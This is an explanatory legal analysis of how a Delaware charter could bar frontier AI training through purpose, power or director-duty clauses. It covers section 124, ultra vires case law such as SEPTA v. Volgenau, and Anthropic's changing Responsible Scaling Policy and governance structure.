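# Barring frontier AI training in a Delaware charter: limits on purpose, limits on powers, and duties on directors

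## Charters, and three ways to write a training ban into one

A Delaware corporation comes into existence when its founders file a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers usually call the charter, with the state. Anyone can order a copy. The charter ranks above the company's bylaws, which are its internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections, and above any policy its managers adopt later. Section 102 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) lists what a charter must contain, such as the company's name and the shares it can issue, as well as optional terms, some of which restrict the company itself. An AI developer that wants to bind itself not to train more powerful models could therefore put the ban in its charter.

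Two provisions of section 102 of the Delaware General Corporation Law leave room for a charter to ban frontier AI training. Section 102(a)(3) requires the charter to state the company's business or purposes. One line covering every lawful activity is enough, and most founders use one, but it takes effect "except for express limitations, if any", so founders can exclude an activity. Section 102(b)(1) permits terms for managing the business and terms "limiting and regulating the powers of the corporation, the directors, and the stockholders", provided they do not conflict with state law. Under that provision, a ban could remove a power from the company or prohibit its directors from taking certain actions.

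A developer's choice among these three methods affects who can enforce the ban and what happens to a contract that breaks it. Understanding why requires knowing who does what inside a corporation.

### Who runs a corporation, and who can sue

Stockholders own the company's shares and elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, manage the business or oversee the people who do. Section 141(a) of the DGCL gives them that role unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day and sign most of its contracts. Stockholders do not manage the company, so one who objects to a training run cannot order the engineers to stop, but can vote for other directors, sell their shares, or go to court.

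A stockholder who sues will often rely on fiduciary duties, which the law places on people who manage property for others. Directors and officers owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. Judges enforce the duty of care leniently because of the business judgment rule. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the rule as barring courts from second-guessing decisions that directors made with care and without conflicts of interest. The rule protects decisions such as whether to buy more computing power. A charter ban is meant to take one such decision away from the directors.

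A stockholder can sue directly when the injury is his own, for instance when the company refuses him a vote that the charter gives him. When the injury is the corporation's, he sues derivatively, on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the choice depends only on who suffered the harm and who would benefit from the remedy. If directors waste company money on a forbidden training run, the company bears the loss, so the claim looks derivative. A derivative plaintiff must first ask the board to bring the suit, or else show that the board could not consider the request impartially.

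The plaintiff also has to choose what to ask for. Damages are money that makes up for a loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial when waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. If the directors approve a forbidden run and the resulting model is very profitable, the corporation's loss will be hard to identify, so a claim for damages may recover little. The model that the ban was meant to prevent will also already exist. Anyone who cares about the ban for safety reasons will therefore want an early injunction.

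Damages may also be unavailable because section 102(b)(7) lets a charter free directors and officers from paying them for some breaches of fiduciary duty. Lawyers call this exculpation. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit, so it covers, roughly, honest carelessness. It also cannot shield officers from claims that belong to the corporation. Even a fully exculpated director can face an injunction, because exculpation covers only damages.

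### Why a published policy may not be enough

A developer can promise restraint much more easily by publishing a policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever scaling ran ahead of the company's safety procedures. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) more plainly describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

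Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures went into the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

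In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy required for future models. As an example, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

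The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board does not need the Trust's consent, and the stockholders have no vote. The changelog in version 3.4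 lists nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

Some people had thought the old policy was more binding than it was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe it as containing a commitment to pause. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, unable to free himself. But a company can rewrite a policy it wrote itself. The argument for using the charter is that a board ordinarily cannot amend it without a stockholder vote.

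Anthropic's reasoning also supports a serious objection to a charter ban. A ban at one company does not slow the others, and the harder it is to undo, the worse it looks if a less careful rival pulls ahead. Section 102(d) of the DGCL offers a partial answer. It allows most charter terms, including those on purposes and powers, to depend on facts outside the charter, including a determination by any person or body, as long as the charter clearly states how those facts operate. So a developer could write a ban that lapses when a competitor trains a larger model, or one that applies only while a named panel finds the risk too high. Such a ban is easier to defend as policy, but it gives the parties more to argue about in court, since somebody has to prove that the outside fact has or has not occurred.

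### What is known of Anthropic's charter

Anthropic already uses its charter for governance more than most companies do. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of Delaware corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

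None of this amounts to a ban. A duty to balance lets the directors decide how to balance, and *Amoral Drift* points out that Delaware's business judgment rule protects those decisions. Experts similarly told Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

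The closest thing to a rule about particular models is a duty to give notice. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside counsel who helped design the Trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), who reviewed the charter as it stood shortly before the share sale, gives an example in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic must notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trustees can then try to stop the transfer through the directors they elect. The clause covers transferring models but not training them.

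Neither account mentions a clause that forbids training, nor does the description of the charter on the S-1's opening pages. *Amoral Drift* quotes the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose clause, which sets out what the organisation will fund and promote and does not exclude large models. These sources show no sign of a training ban in the charter of a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, but they don't rule one out. Charters are long, companies restate them often, and commentators tend to read them for voting rights. Certainty would require reading every developer's current certificate.

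There is little sign that Anthropic wants such a clause, either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Charters can also change. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed copies another researcher had obtained from the state, found that the 2021 benefit clause included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the present wording. How much protection a stockholder vote provides depends on the stockholders. A holder with 50.1% of the general vote, which Anthropic's founders have through their company, can carry an ordinary vote alone.

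Anthropic's initial public offering increased the number of people who might sue to enforce a training ban, if the charter contained one. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and Anthropic (2026) announced its closing on 20 November.

### Purpose, power, authority and duty

People who discuss charter bans tend to confuse four ideas that the law treats very differently. Suppose the treasurer of a village choir, organised as a corporation, buys a piano for $5,000 in the choir's name. Each of the four ideas corresponds to a different possible problem with that purchase.

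A corporation's purpose is the set of activities it exists to carry on. If a choir's charter limits it to performing unaccompanied music, for example, performing with a piano is outside its purpose.

The charter might instead provide that the choir cannot own anything except sheet music. The choir would then lack the power to buy a piano, since a power is the legal ability to do an act and have it take legal effect. No officer could make the purchase valid, even if the whole committee agreed with her, because an officer can only exercise powers the choir has.

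Suppose instead that the choir can own whatever it likes, but the treasurer may spend only $500 without the committee's consent. If she spends more, she exceeds her authority, which is the right of a person or board to act for the corporation. The committee can fix this by approving the purchase, but its approval would not help if the choir itself lacked the power to buy.

Finally, the treasurer may have full authority to spend $5,000, but the members have told her not to buy a piano and she buys one anyway. She has broken a duty, an obligation to do something or refrain from it. The choir owns the piano and must pay the shop, and the members have a complaint against the treasurer.

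Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) gives the classic account of the difference between lacking a power and being under a duty. For Hohfeld, a person has a legal power when she can change somebody's legal position by a voluntary act, such as making a contract or transferring ownership. The opposite of a power is a disability. Duties belong to a separate set of ideas. A duty is what one person owes another, who has a right to it, and its opposite is a privilege, the freedom to act or not. Since the two sets are independent, someone can have the power to do a thing and a duty not to do it. The treasurer, for example, has the power to buy the piano, but under her instructions she has a duty not to.

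When someone breaches a duty, the transaction normally stands and somebody has a claim against the person who breached it. But a transaction that the corporation had no power to make is, in principle, void. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers". A developer that wants its ban to hold will prefer prohibited transactions to be void, though section 124 of the DGCL restricts claims that a Delaware corporation acted beyond its powers.

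Hohfeld's distinction also shows why removing a legal power is an awkward way to ban training. Training a model means running an enormous amount of arithmetic on chips, which does not change anyone's legal position. In Hohfeld's strict sense, a company exercises no legal power by training a model, so removing a power does not stop it. Removing a power instead affects the legal acts around a training run, such as the many contracts for chips, electricity and data centre space that a large run needs. Corporate lawyers also use "power" more broadly, for a company's capacity to carry on an activity at all, and a charter can use the word in that sense.

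### Example Labs

Example Labs is an imaginary AI developer incorporated in Delaware. Its charter defines a Covered Training Run as any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. The company wants to forbid these runs, and its lawyers draft three alternative clauses, one for each route.

The purpose draft relies on section 102(a)(3):

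> The Corporation's purpose is to engage in any lawful act or activity open to a Delaware corporation, except any Covered Training Run.

The power draft relies on section 102(b)(1). Under section 102(c) a charter need not list the powers that the DGCL confers, so the clause only has to subtract one:

> The Corporation shall have no power to conduct a Covered Training Run or to enter into any contract for one.

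The duty draft relies on section 102(b)(1) as well, but its subject is the directors:

> The directors shall not approve a Covered Training Run and shall take all reasonable steps to prevent the Corporation from conducting one.

The figure of 10^26 is a placeholder. A fixed number is a crude measure of how powerful a model is, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation. A ban that stops the strongest models one year may allow equally strong ones a few years later. A drafter might prefer some other measure of capability, and with any count of operations would have to decide how to count, including whether later fine-tuning of a finished model adds to its total. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses the same figure and counts fine-tuning. Section 102(d) would also let the charter tie the threshold to a number that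 an outside body revises, which may be the only way to keep it current.

After adopting its charter, Example Labs signs a five-year, $10 billion compute contract, an agreement to buy computing capacity for training models. The capacity is for a run well above the threshold. The sum is large but realistic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's amended filing, about ninety times as much.

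Signing the same contract is a different kind of violation under each clause. Under the purpose draft, Example Labs has agreed to pay for an activity outside its corporate purpose. Under the power draft, it has tried to make a contract that its charter gives it no power to make. The duty draft does not limit the company's power, so the supplier has a contract that the company was able to make, and the fault lies with any directors who approved the run or failed to take reasonable steps against it.

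## What section 124 leaves of the ultra vires doctrine

By the late nineteenth century, English and American courts held that a corporation could do only what the legislature and its own founding documents allowed. A contract outside those limits was void. Under that rule, either the purpose draft or the power draft would void Example Labs' compute contract. Delaware abandoned most of the rule in 1967. Section 124 of the DGCL contains what remains, and it controls who can invoke either clause in court and what remedies they can seek.

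### Two railway cases

The leading English case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v. Riche*, which the House of Lords decided in 1875. The company's memorandum of association, which served as its purpose clause, allowed it to make railway carriages and to carry on business as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it. When the company backed out, Riche sued. The Lords read "general contractors" narrowly, to cover only work connected with mechanical engineering, so building a whole railway fell outside the company's objects. Riche also argued that the shareholders had ratified the contract. The Lords held that even a unanimous vote could not have ratified it, because the company had never had the power to make it.

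In *Central Transportation Company v. Pullman's Palace Car Company* (1891), the US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a deal that both sides had performed for years. Central, a Pennsylvania company that operated sleeping cars, had leased its whole business to Pullman for 99 years at $264,000 a year and promised not to compete. Pullman paid for more than a decade and then stopped. When Central sued for the rent, Pullman argued that Central had no power to lease away the business Pennsylvania had created it to run. The Court agreed, holding that the lease was void and that performance could not make it enforceable. At most, Central could bring a different claim for the value of the property it had handed over.

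The Ashbury company got out of its promise by citing its own memorandum, and Pullman did so by citing the other party's charter. Noble (2012), in *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau*, quotes a Delaware treatise that calls the doctrine a "double-edged sword" that either party could use to get out of its liabilities.

Under the old rule, either party could use Example Labs' safety clause to escape a bad bargain, even if it cared nothing about the risks of large models. The company could stop paying if the price of computing capacity halved a year into the contract, and the supplier could sell the capacity to somebody else if the price doubled. A safety-minded founder might still regret losing the old rule, because it would help to enforce the ban. A supplier that could not sue for its money would have a strong reason to read the charter first and turn the business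 down.

### The 1967 revision

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1 of Title 8*, the general revision of 1967, weakened the ultra vires doctrine in two ways. It allowed a one-line purpose clause that a company can hardly exceed, and it added section 124 for companies that could still exceed theirs. Section 124's wording has barely changed since. The current Delaware Code reorders the heading and replaces one "his" with a longer phrase about officers and directors.

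Both the purpose draft and the power draft bring back a limit that a company can overstep, so their effect depends on section 124.

Section 124's general rule is that no act of a corporation, and no transfer of property to or by it, is invalid "by reason of the fact" that the corporation lacked the capacity or power for it. Other grounds of invalidity remain. If somebody obtained the compute contract by fraud, or a junior employee signed it without permission, section 124 does not make it valid.

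The rule also does not give the corporation the missing power. The charter limit stays in place, and the same sentence of section 124 lists the proceedings in which someone may rely on it, so it is a little misleading to say that section 124 abolishes ultra vires. Under the power draft, Example Labs would still be acting beyond its powers if it signed the compute contract, but the contract would not be invalid for that reason.

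The general rule makes no exception for outsiders who knew about the limit. Under this rule, a supplier that read Example Labs' charter before signing would hold as good a contract as one that never read it. The supplier's knowledge could still count against it if a stockholder later asked a judge to set the contract aside, because that decision depends partly on fairness.

The rule also appears to cover the purpose draft, even though that draft does not mention powers. Section 121(a) gives a corporation its general powers only so far as they are "necessary or convenient" to the purposes in its charter. If the charter excludes covered training runs from those purposes, the company arguably has no power to pursue one, and section 124 would apply to both drafts in the same way.

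### The three proceedings

In the first proceeding, a stockholder sues the corporation for an injunction against a transfer of property or "the doing of any act or acts", which is broad enough to include running a training job on the company's own chips. If the company is acting under a contract, the judge may also set the contract aside, provided that every party to it is a party to the suit and the judge thinks the result equitable. The judge may then award compensation, but not for lost profits.

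The paragraph sets no minimum shareholding. If Anthropic's charter contained a ban, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock, would count as a stockholder under the paragraph, and so would someone who owned a single share. An employee or a safety charity with no stock would have no claim under it, even if they knew a great deal about the training run.

The second proceeding is a claim by the corporation against a present or former officer or director for loss caused by that person's unauthorised act. The corporation can sue directly or through a receiver or trustee, for instance after it becomes insolvent, and stockholders can sue on its behalf. Suppose Example Labs' board approves a covered training run and is then voted out. The new directors could have the company sue the old ones for what the run cost. They could not use this provision to recover the money from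 the supplier, because it covers only claims against officers and directors.

The third proceeding is a suit by Delaware's Attorney General to dissolve the corporation or to enjoin it from transacting unauthorised business. It is the only one of the three not based on an interest in the company, and it happens only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

Section 124's list does not include a defence to a suit for payment. If the supplier sues Example Labs for an unpaid instalment, the company cannot argue that its charter denied it the power to sign. Nor can the supplier argue that the company lacked the power if Example Labs sues for capacity that never arrived. Section 124 thus rules out the defences that the Ashbury company and Pullman used. It gives competitors and customers no claim of their own. The list also omits a stockholder's suit for damages in his own name after the act is finished,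 and that omission decided half of the main Delaware case on the section.

### SEPTA v. Volgenau

SRA International sold technology services, mainly to the US government. Ernst Volgenau founded it in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 2002 by holding shares with ten votes each. He owned 21.8% of the equity but controlled about 71.8% of the votes. SRA's charter limited what he could gain from that control by requiring that holders of each class of common stock receive "equal per share payments or distributions" in a merger.

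In 2011 the private equity firm Providence agreed to buy SRA for $31.25 a share. Volgenau received cash for 59% of his shares, while the other stockholders received cash for all of theirs. He exchanged another 4.8 million shares, worth $150 million at the deal price, for a stake in the new owner and a $30 million note, which would be paid only from the proceeds of any sale of certain subsidiaries.

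The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) owned SRA stock and thought Volgenau had received a better deal than the other stockholders. It sued in April 2011 and moved for a preliminary injunction over gaps in SRA's disclosures to stockholders, but withdrew the motion when the defendants disclosed more. In July, holders of 81.3% of the shares not held by Volgenau or his affiliates approved the merger, and it closed.

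SEPTA continued with a claim that the merger was invalid because it broke the charter's equal-payment clause, and that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by approving it. SRA and its other directors answered that section 124 barred the whole claim, because SEPTA was no longer asking for an injunction, was not suing on SRA's behalf, and was not the Attorney General.

John Noble, a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, accepted half of that argument in August 2012. Noble reasoned that the section exists so that people can rely on their agreements with corporations. Claiming that the charter made the merger invalid meant claiming that the merger could not have occurred, and the section restricts claims of that kind. SEPTA had lost its chance to make that claim, and the merger stood.

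The claim against the directors survived. In Noble's view, a corporation's act can be valid even though the people who caused it breached their duties by doing so. The legislature could have said that directors who make a company violate its charter commit no breach, but it wrote a statute about the acts of corporations. Noble conceded that the line between the corporation's act and the directors' conduct is "a fine one". The Race to the Bottom's *Delaware Law, Voidable Transactions, and the Implications for the Duty of Loyalty* also reads the ruling as leaving fiduciary claims outside the section.

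In Noble's example, a company copies its directors' ordinary fiduciary duties into its charter, so every breach of duty is also a charter violation. If section 124 barred stockholders from suing directly for damages over charter violations, the company would have shielded its directors from those suits by writing their duties down. Noble rejected that result. By the same reasoning, section 124 would not protect directors who broke the duty draft merely because the duty appeared in the charter.

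He also distinguished a corporation's power to act from an individual's authority to act for it. He relied on Ohio and Colorado decisions holding that limits on ultra vires claims do not prevent anyone from arguing that a particular officer had no authority to commit the company. In the earlier example of the village choir, section 124 would apply if the choir had no power to own a piano, but not if the treasurer overspent her $500 limit.

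SEPTA lost the rest of its case a year later. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau, et al*, Noble (2013) gave every defendant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He held that "equal" payments need not take the same form, so Volgenau could accept stock and a note while others took cash. It was a closer question whether his package was worth more. SEPTA's expert valued SRA at $41 to $43 a share. If that was right, Volgenau had kept part of a company that everyone else sold for too little.

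The directors could not remember whether the board had specifically discussed the comparison. But they had believed that Volgenau was getting the same as everyone else or less, partly because the note was so risky. A financial adviser had also told them that the price was fair. Noble found no evidence that they had knowingly disregarded the charter. The merger stood despite the equal-payment clause, and no director had to pay anything.

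A clause with a number leaves less room for that kind of honest mistake than the word "equal" does, but it still leaves some. If the charter did not make clear whether fine-tuning counts, Example Labs' directors might sincerely believe it does not, and a court might excuse them even if they were wrong.

### Whether the section covers every charter violation

The 2012 ruling surprised a writer on Widener Law's blog, who objected in a post titled "Section 124 Unchained". The writer had understood the section to concern claims that a corporation had exceeded the powers the state gave it. They saw ultra vires as mostly a question of corporate purpose, and thought the all-purpose clauses in modern charters had nearly eliminated the doctrine. A dispute about whether one stockholder received more than another in a merger did not look to them like an ultra vires problem.

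The writer's second worry was that, on Noble's reading, section 124 might block challenges to other breaches of a charter. If a charter required a supermajority vote for a merger, and stockholders discovered after closing that the company had never obtained it, they might be unable to challenge the merger. If a charter forbade new senior stock without the consent of an existing class, members of that class might lose their challenge once the company had issued the shares. The writer also cited *Moran v. Household*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court first upheld the poison pill, a takeover defence that gives stockholders rights to acquire stock. The challengers argued that no statute authorised the company to issue the rights. The court considered that argument on its merits, although on Noble's reading it could apparently have dismissed any claim to set the rights aside.

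The wording of section 124 gives the objection considerable support. The general rule refers to the capacity or power of "the corporation", whereas section 102(b)(1) also names the directors and stockholders, so the drafters knew how to include them. The neighbouring provisions also concern what a company as a whole can do. Section 126, for example, denies corporations the power to issue notes that circulate as money.

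SRA's clause fits that wording badly. In Hohfeld's terms, it gave stockholders a right to equal payment and put SRA under a matching duty. SRA had the power to merge. If it paid unequally, the natural consequence would be a claim for the shortfall, with no need to ask whether the merger was valid. The missing supermajority vote is a different problem, because a company that needs a 67% vote can merge but has to get the vote first.

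The broader reading of section 124 has some support. Section 121(a) lists the charter among the sources of a corporation's powers, so a charter restriction can plausibly reduce them. A buyer of a company also needs certainty at least as much as a buyer of goods. And section 124 uses the looser word "unauthorized" when it describes the three proceedings. But those proceedings are only ways to assert "such lack of capacity or power", so that word probably does not expand the rule.

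*Moran* is a weaker example than it first appears, because it is hard to reconcile with either reading. The argument that no statute authorised the rights concerns corporate power, even in the narrow sense. If section 124 should have ended that challenge under Noble's reading, it should also have ended it under the Widener writer's. The parties may not have raised section 124.

SEPTA's pleading also limits what the 2012 ruling decided. SEPTA told the court that it was bringing a contract claim, with the charter as the contract, but Noble held it to its complaint, which alleged that the merger was "invalid". He accepted that stockholders can sue directly when a company breaches its charter, citing earlier cases that had allowed it. A stockholder might therefore avoid the problem by asking for the money the charter promised without challenging the transaction's validity.

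Two decisions from 2026 touch on the dispute indirectly. In *Moelis*, a case about a stockholders' agreement, the Delaware Supreme Court found that the contested terms were at most voidable and that the challenge came too late, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). In the Court of Chancery, Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, quotes a passage from *Moelis* that defines ultra vires acts, for the purpose of deciding what is void, as including "acts specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter".

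That definition counts against the Widener writer's view that ultra vires is about powers conferred by the state, since a charter prohibition is the company's own doing. It also describes the power draft almost perfectly. But it is hard to reconcile with section 124, under which even a specifically prohibited act is not invalid for lack of power. The justices were deciding whether a plaintiff had waited too long to challenge a governance agreement, and the case involved no charter ban on a line of business. Relying on the passage to argue that a forbidden compute contract is void would therefore be risky.

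Older cases about stock support the opposite view. Laster reviews *Waggoner v. Laster* (1990), in which the board of STAAR Surgical gave its chief executive preferred shares with extra votes, although the charter did not allow the board to grant voting rights. The Delaware Supreme Court held the voting rights void. Section 124 had been in force for 23 years, and if it protected every act that violates a charter, the chief executive would have had an obvious argument for keeping his votes. Yet the section plays no part in Laster's account of the case. Laster doubts that *Waggoner* is still good law after *Moelis*, for reasons unrelated to section 124.

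A drafter should probably treat the breadth of section 124 as an open question. Section 124 governs Example Labs' purpose draft and power draft on either a broad or a narrow reading, because both clauses limit what the corporation itself can do.

The two readings lead to different results for the duty draft. On the broad reading, section 124 would prevent anyone from using that clause to attack the compute contract's validity, except in the three proceedings. On the narrow reading, the section does not apply, because the clause restricts the directors and leaves the corporation's power intact. Someone could then argue that the directors had no authority to approve the contract and that it never bound Example Labs. The supplier could not rely on section 124 in response, though it might well defeat the argument under the law of agency, which often protects people who reasonably rely on an officer's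 apparent authority. In this one respect, the duty draft could expose the supplier to more argument than a clause denying the company any power to sign, even though the duty draft seems gentlest on outsiders.

### Why invalidity does not matter for the training run itself

These cases concerned mergers, leases and shares, which exist only because the law recognises them, so a judge who declares a lease void ends it. Training a model, however, is a physical process. If a judge declared a finished covered training run invalid, the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would stay on the same disks and the model would work as well as before.

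The old ultra vires doctrine also could not undo an act once it was completed. If Riche had finished the Belgian railway before the House of Lords ruled, the decision would have determined whether he could collect his money, but the track would have stayed in place. Section 124 therefore weakens a training ban less than it seems to, because the remedy it takes away, invalidity, could never have undone a completed training run.

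Under section 124, a stockholder or the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a banned training run, but they have to act before it ends. Suppose Example Labs begins a covered run on 1 March that will take 90 days. A stockholder who sues on 1 April can ask the court to halt the remaining two months, but by 1 July the run is over. A stockholder who sues then can still try to hold the directors responsible, but Noble expected direct claims of that sort to be rare outside the sale of a company.

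The Widener Law paper points out that a strict reading of section 124 should help plaintiffs who sue early. If stockholders can never undo a transaction after it closes, they can more easily show the irreparable harm that a preliminary injunction requires. The argument is at least as strong for a training run, because declaring the run invalid afterward would be useless even if section 124 allowed it.

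Example Labs could also give late plaintiffs something to enjoin. All three of its drafts forbid the covered training run, but none forbids using the model afterwards, so once training ends the company can sell access to the model or copy it to new data centres. If the power draft also denied the company power to use, sell or disclose any model from a covered training run, each of those acts would also be prohibited, and a stockholder could sue to stop it under the first proceeding. The model would still exist, but training it in secret would be much less attractive because the company could not openly profit from it.

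The second proceeding lets the corporation sue directors and officers for losses caused by their unauthorised acts. Few directors could repay much of a $10 billion contract, so the proceeding may be more useful as a deterrent than as a source of compensation. The supplier can still enforce its contract unless a court sets it aside.

Invalidity still matters for the compute contract because a court can change the part that has not yet been performed. A stockholder who sues at the end of the contract's second year is too late to stop any finished training run, but can ask the court to set aside the remaining three years of capacity. A supplier that had read the charter would know of that risk when it signed. Section 124 has removed most of a supplier's old reason to check the charter, and this risk is the main reason left.

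## Narrowing the corporation's purpose

Example Labs' draft purpose clause combines the standard formula in section 102(a)(3), "any lawful act or activity", with one express exclusion, which is the only part of the draft that forbids anything. The Delaware General Assembly adopted the wording of section 102(a)(3) in 1967 and has not changed it.

### Why a list of good purposes forbids nothing

A founder might prefer a more positive clause, such as "to conduct AI safety research, to build beneficial AI systems, and to engage in any lawful act or activity", but that clause would permit a covered training run. Under the Delaware Code, the "any lawful act or activity" wording can appear "either alone or with other businesses or purposes", and it has the same effect either way. It already includes safety research and beneficial systems, so naming them does not change the scope of the purpose.

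Two charters from other states illustrate how common such broad clauses are. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman 2021) quotes the original clause of Ben & Jerry's, which covered making and selling ice cream and "any other lawful business" connected with it or likely to promote the company's interests. The purpose clause of the craft retailer Hobby Lobby runs to seventeen paragraphs and also allows any lawful business that helps the company. Both companies are known for their social or religious missions, but they set those missions out in separate statements.

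Deleting the general formula would make the list exhaustive. But Example Labs would then have to list everything it might ever want to do, and "AI research" on that list would arguably include a covered run. The word "only" has a similar effect. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, offers a sample clause under which a company may pursue "only businesses that benefit diversified equity investors" and that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy. A judge would need extensive economic analysis to apply that clause. An express exclusion with a numerical threshold is much easier to enforce, even if the threshold is crude.

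### Who used to want narrow purposes

For most of corporate history, a king or a legislature granted each charter separately, for a particular activity. The Philadelphia Contributionship, which Pollman describes as the first American business corporation, received its charter in 1768 to insure houses against fire. This system let politicians give valuable privileges to their friends, so during the nineteenth century the states moved to general laws that let anyone incorporate by filing the right document. Connecticut's law of 1837 already allowed manufacturing, mining "or any other lawful business".

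Pollman draws on work by Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler to explain why stockholders had valued the narrow clauses. Many early stockholders were local merchants, farmers and landholders who used the company's services and wanted it to keep providing them. The ultra vires doctrine let them insist on that. Later investors mostly wanted a profit, and a narrow purpose made it harder for the company to move into a more profitable business.

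A training ban needs stockholders of the older kind, who hold shares for more than the return. Someone who holds Example Labs shares only for the return has little reason to pay lawyers to stop a covered run, because he will gain if it produces a profitable model. In *Should Corporations have a Purpose?*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) treat purpose as a voluntary tool that lets a company commit to the core policies of its business model for the benefit of its participants, and they contrast this with using purpose to promote public policies. The ban could fit their account if customers or staff chose Example Labs because of it. But most of the people the ban is meant to protect own no stock and could not sue.

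### Whether a limit on purpose is a limit on power

Section 124 refers to a corporation's "capacity or power", not its purpose, so it governs the purpose draft only if an act outside the company's purposes is also beyond its powers. Section 121(a) seems to connect purposes and powers, but not completely.

On the most natural reading of section 121(a) of the Delaware Code, Example Labs has the power to sign the compute contract and run the chips, even for an excluded purpose. The section begins "In addition to the powers enumerated in § 122" and then grants the powers found elsewhere in the chapter, in other laws and in the charter, along with incidental ones, "so far as such powers and privileges are necessary or convenient" to the stated purposes. On that reading, "such powers" means the additional ones, so the limit does not apply to the section 122 powers. Those include making contracts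 and using property, and every corporation has them "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation".

Cox and Hazen's treatise calls purposes and powers "fundamentally different" (*The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*). A purpose is the business a company carries on, such as selling shoes, and its powers are the methods it may use, such as borrowing money. A shoe company that borrows money to open a casino has the power to borrow but is acting outside its purpose. Section 122 also gives some support for the distinction, because it lets a corporation lend money "for its corporate purposes" but attaches no such condition to making ordinary contracts. This suggests that the drafters knew how to tie a power to purpose when they wanted to.

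Other parts of the statute treat entering a line of business as exercising a power. Section 126 denies Delaware corporations "the power of carrying on the business of receiving deposits of money", and section 125 denies them the power to conduct a private trade school without state approval. Section 124 lets the Attorney General sue to stop "unauthorized business". A business that the company's own charter excludes is a more obvious example of this than deposit-taking, though the phrase could refer to deposit-taking alone.

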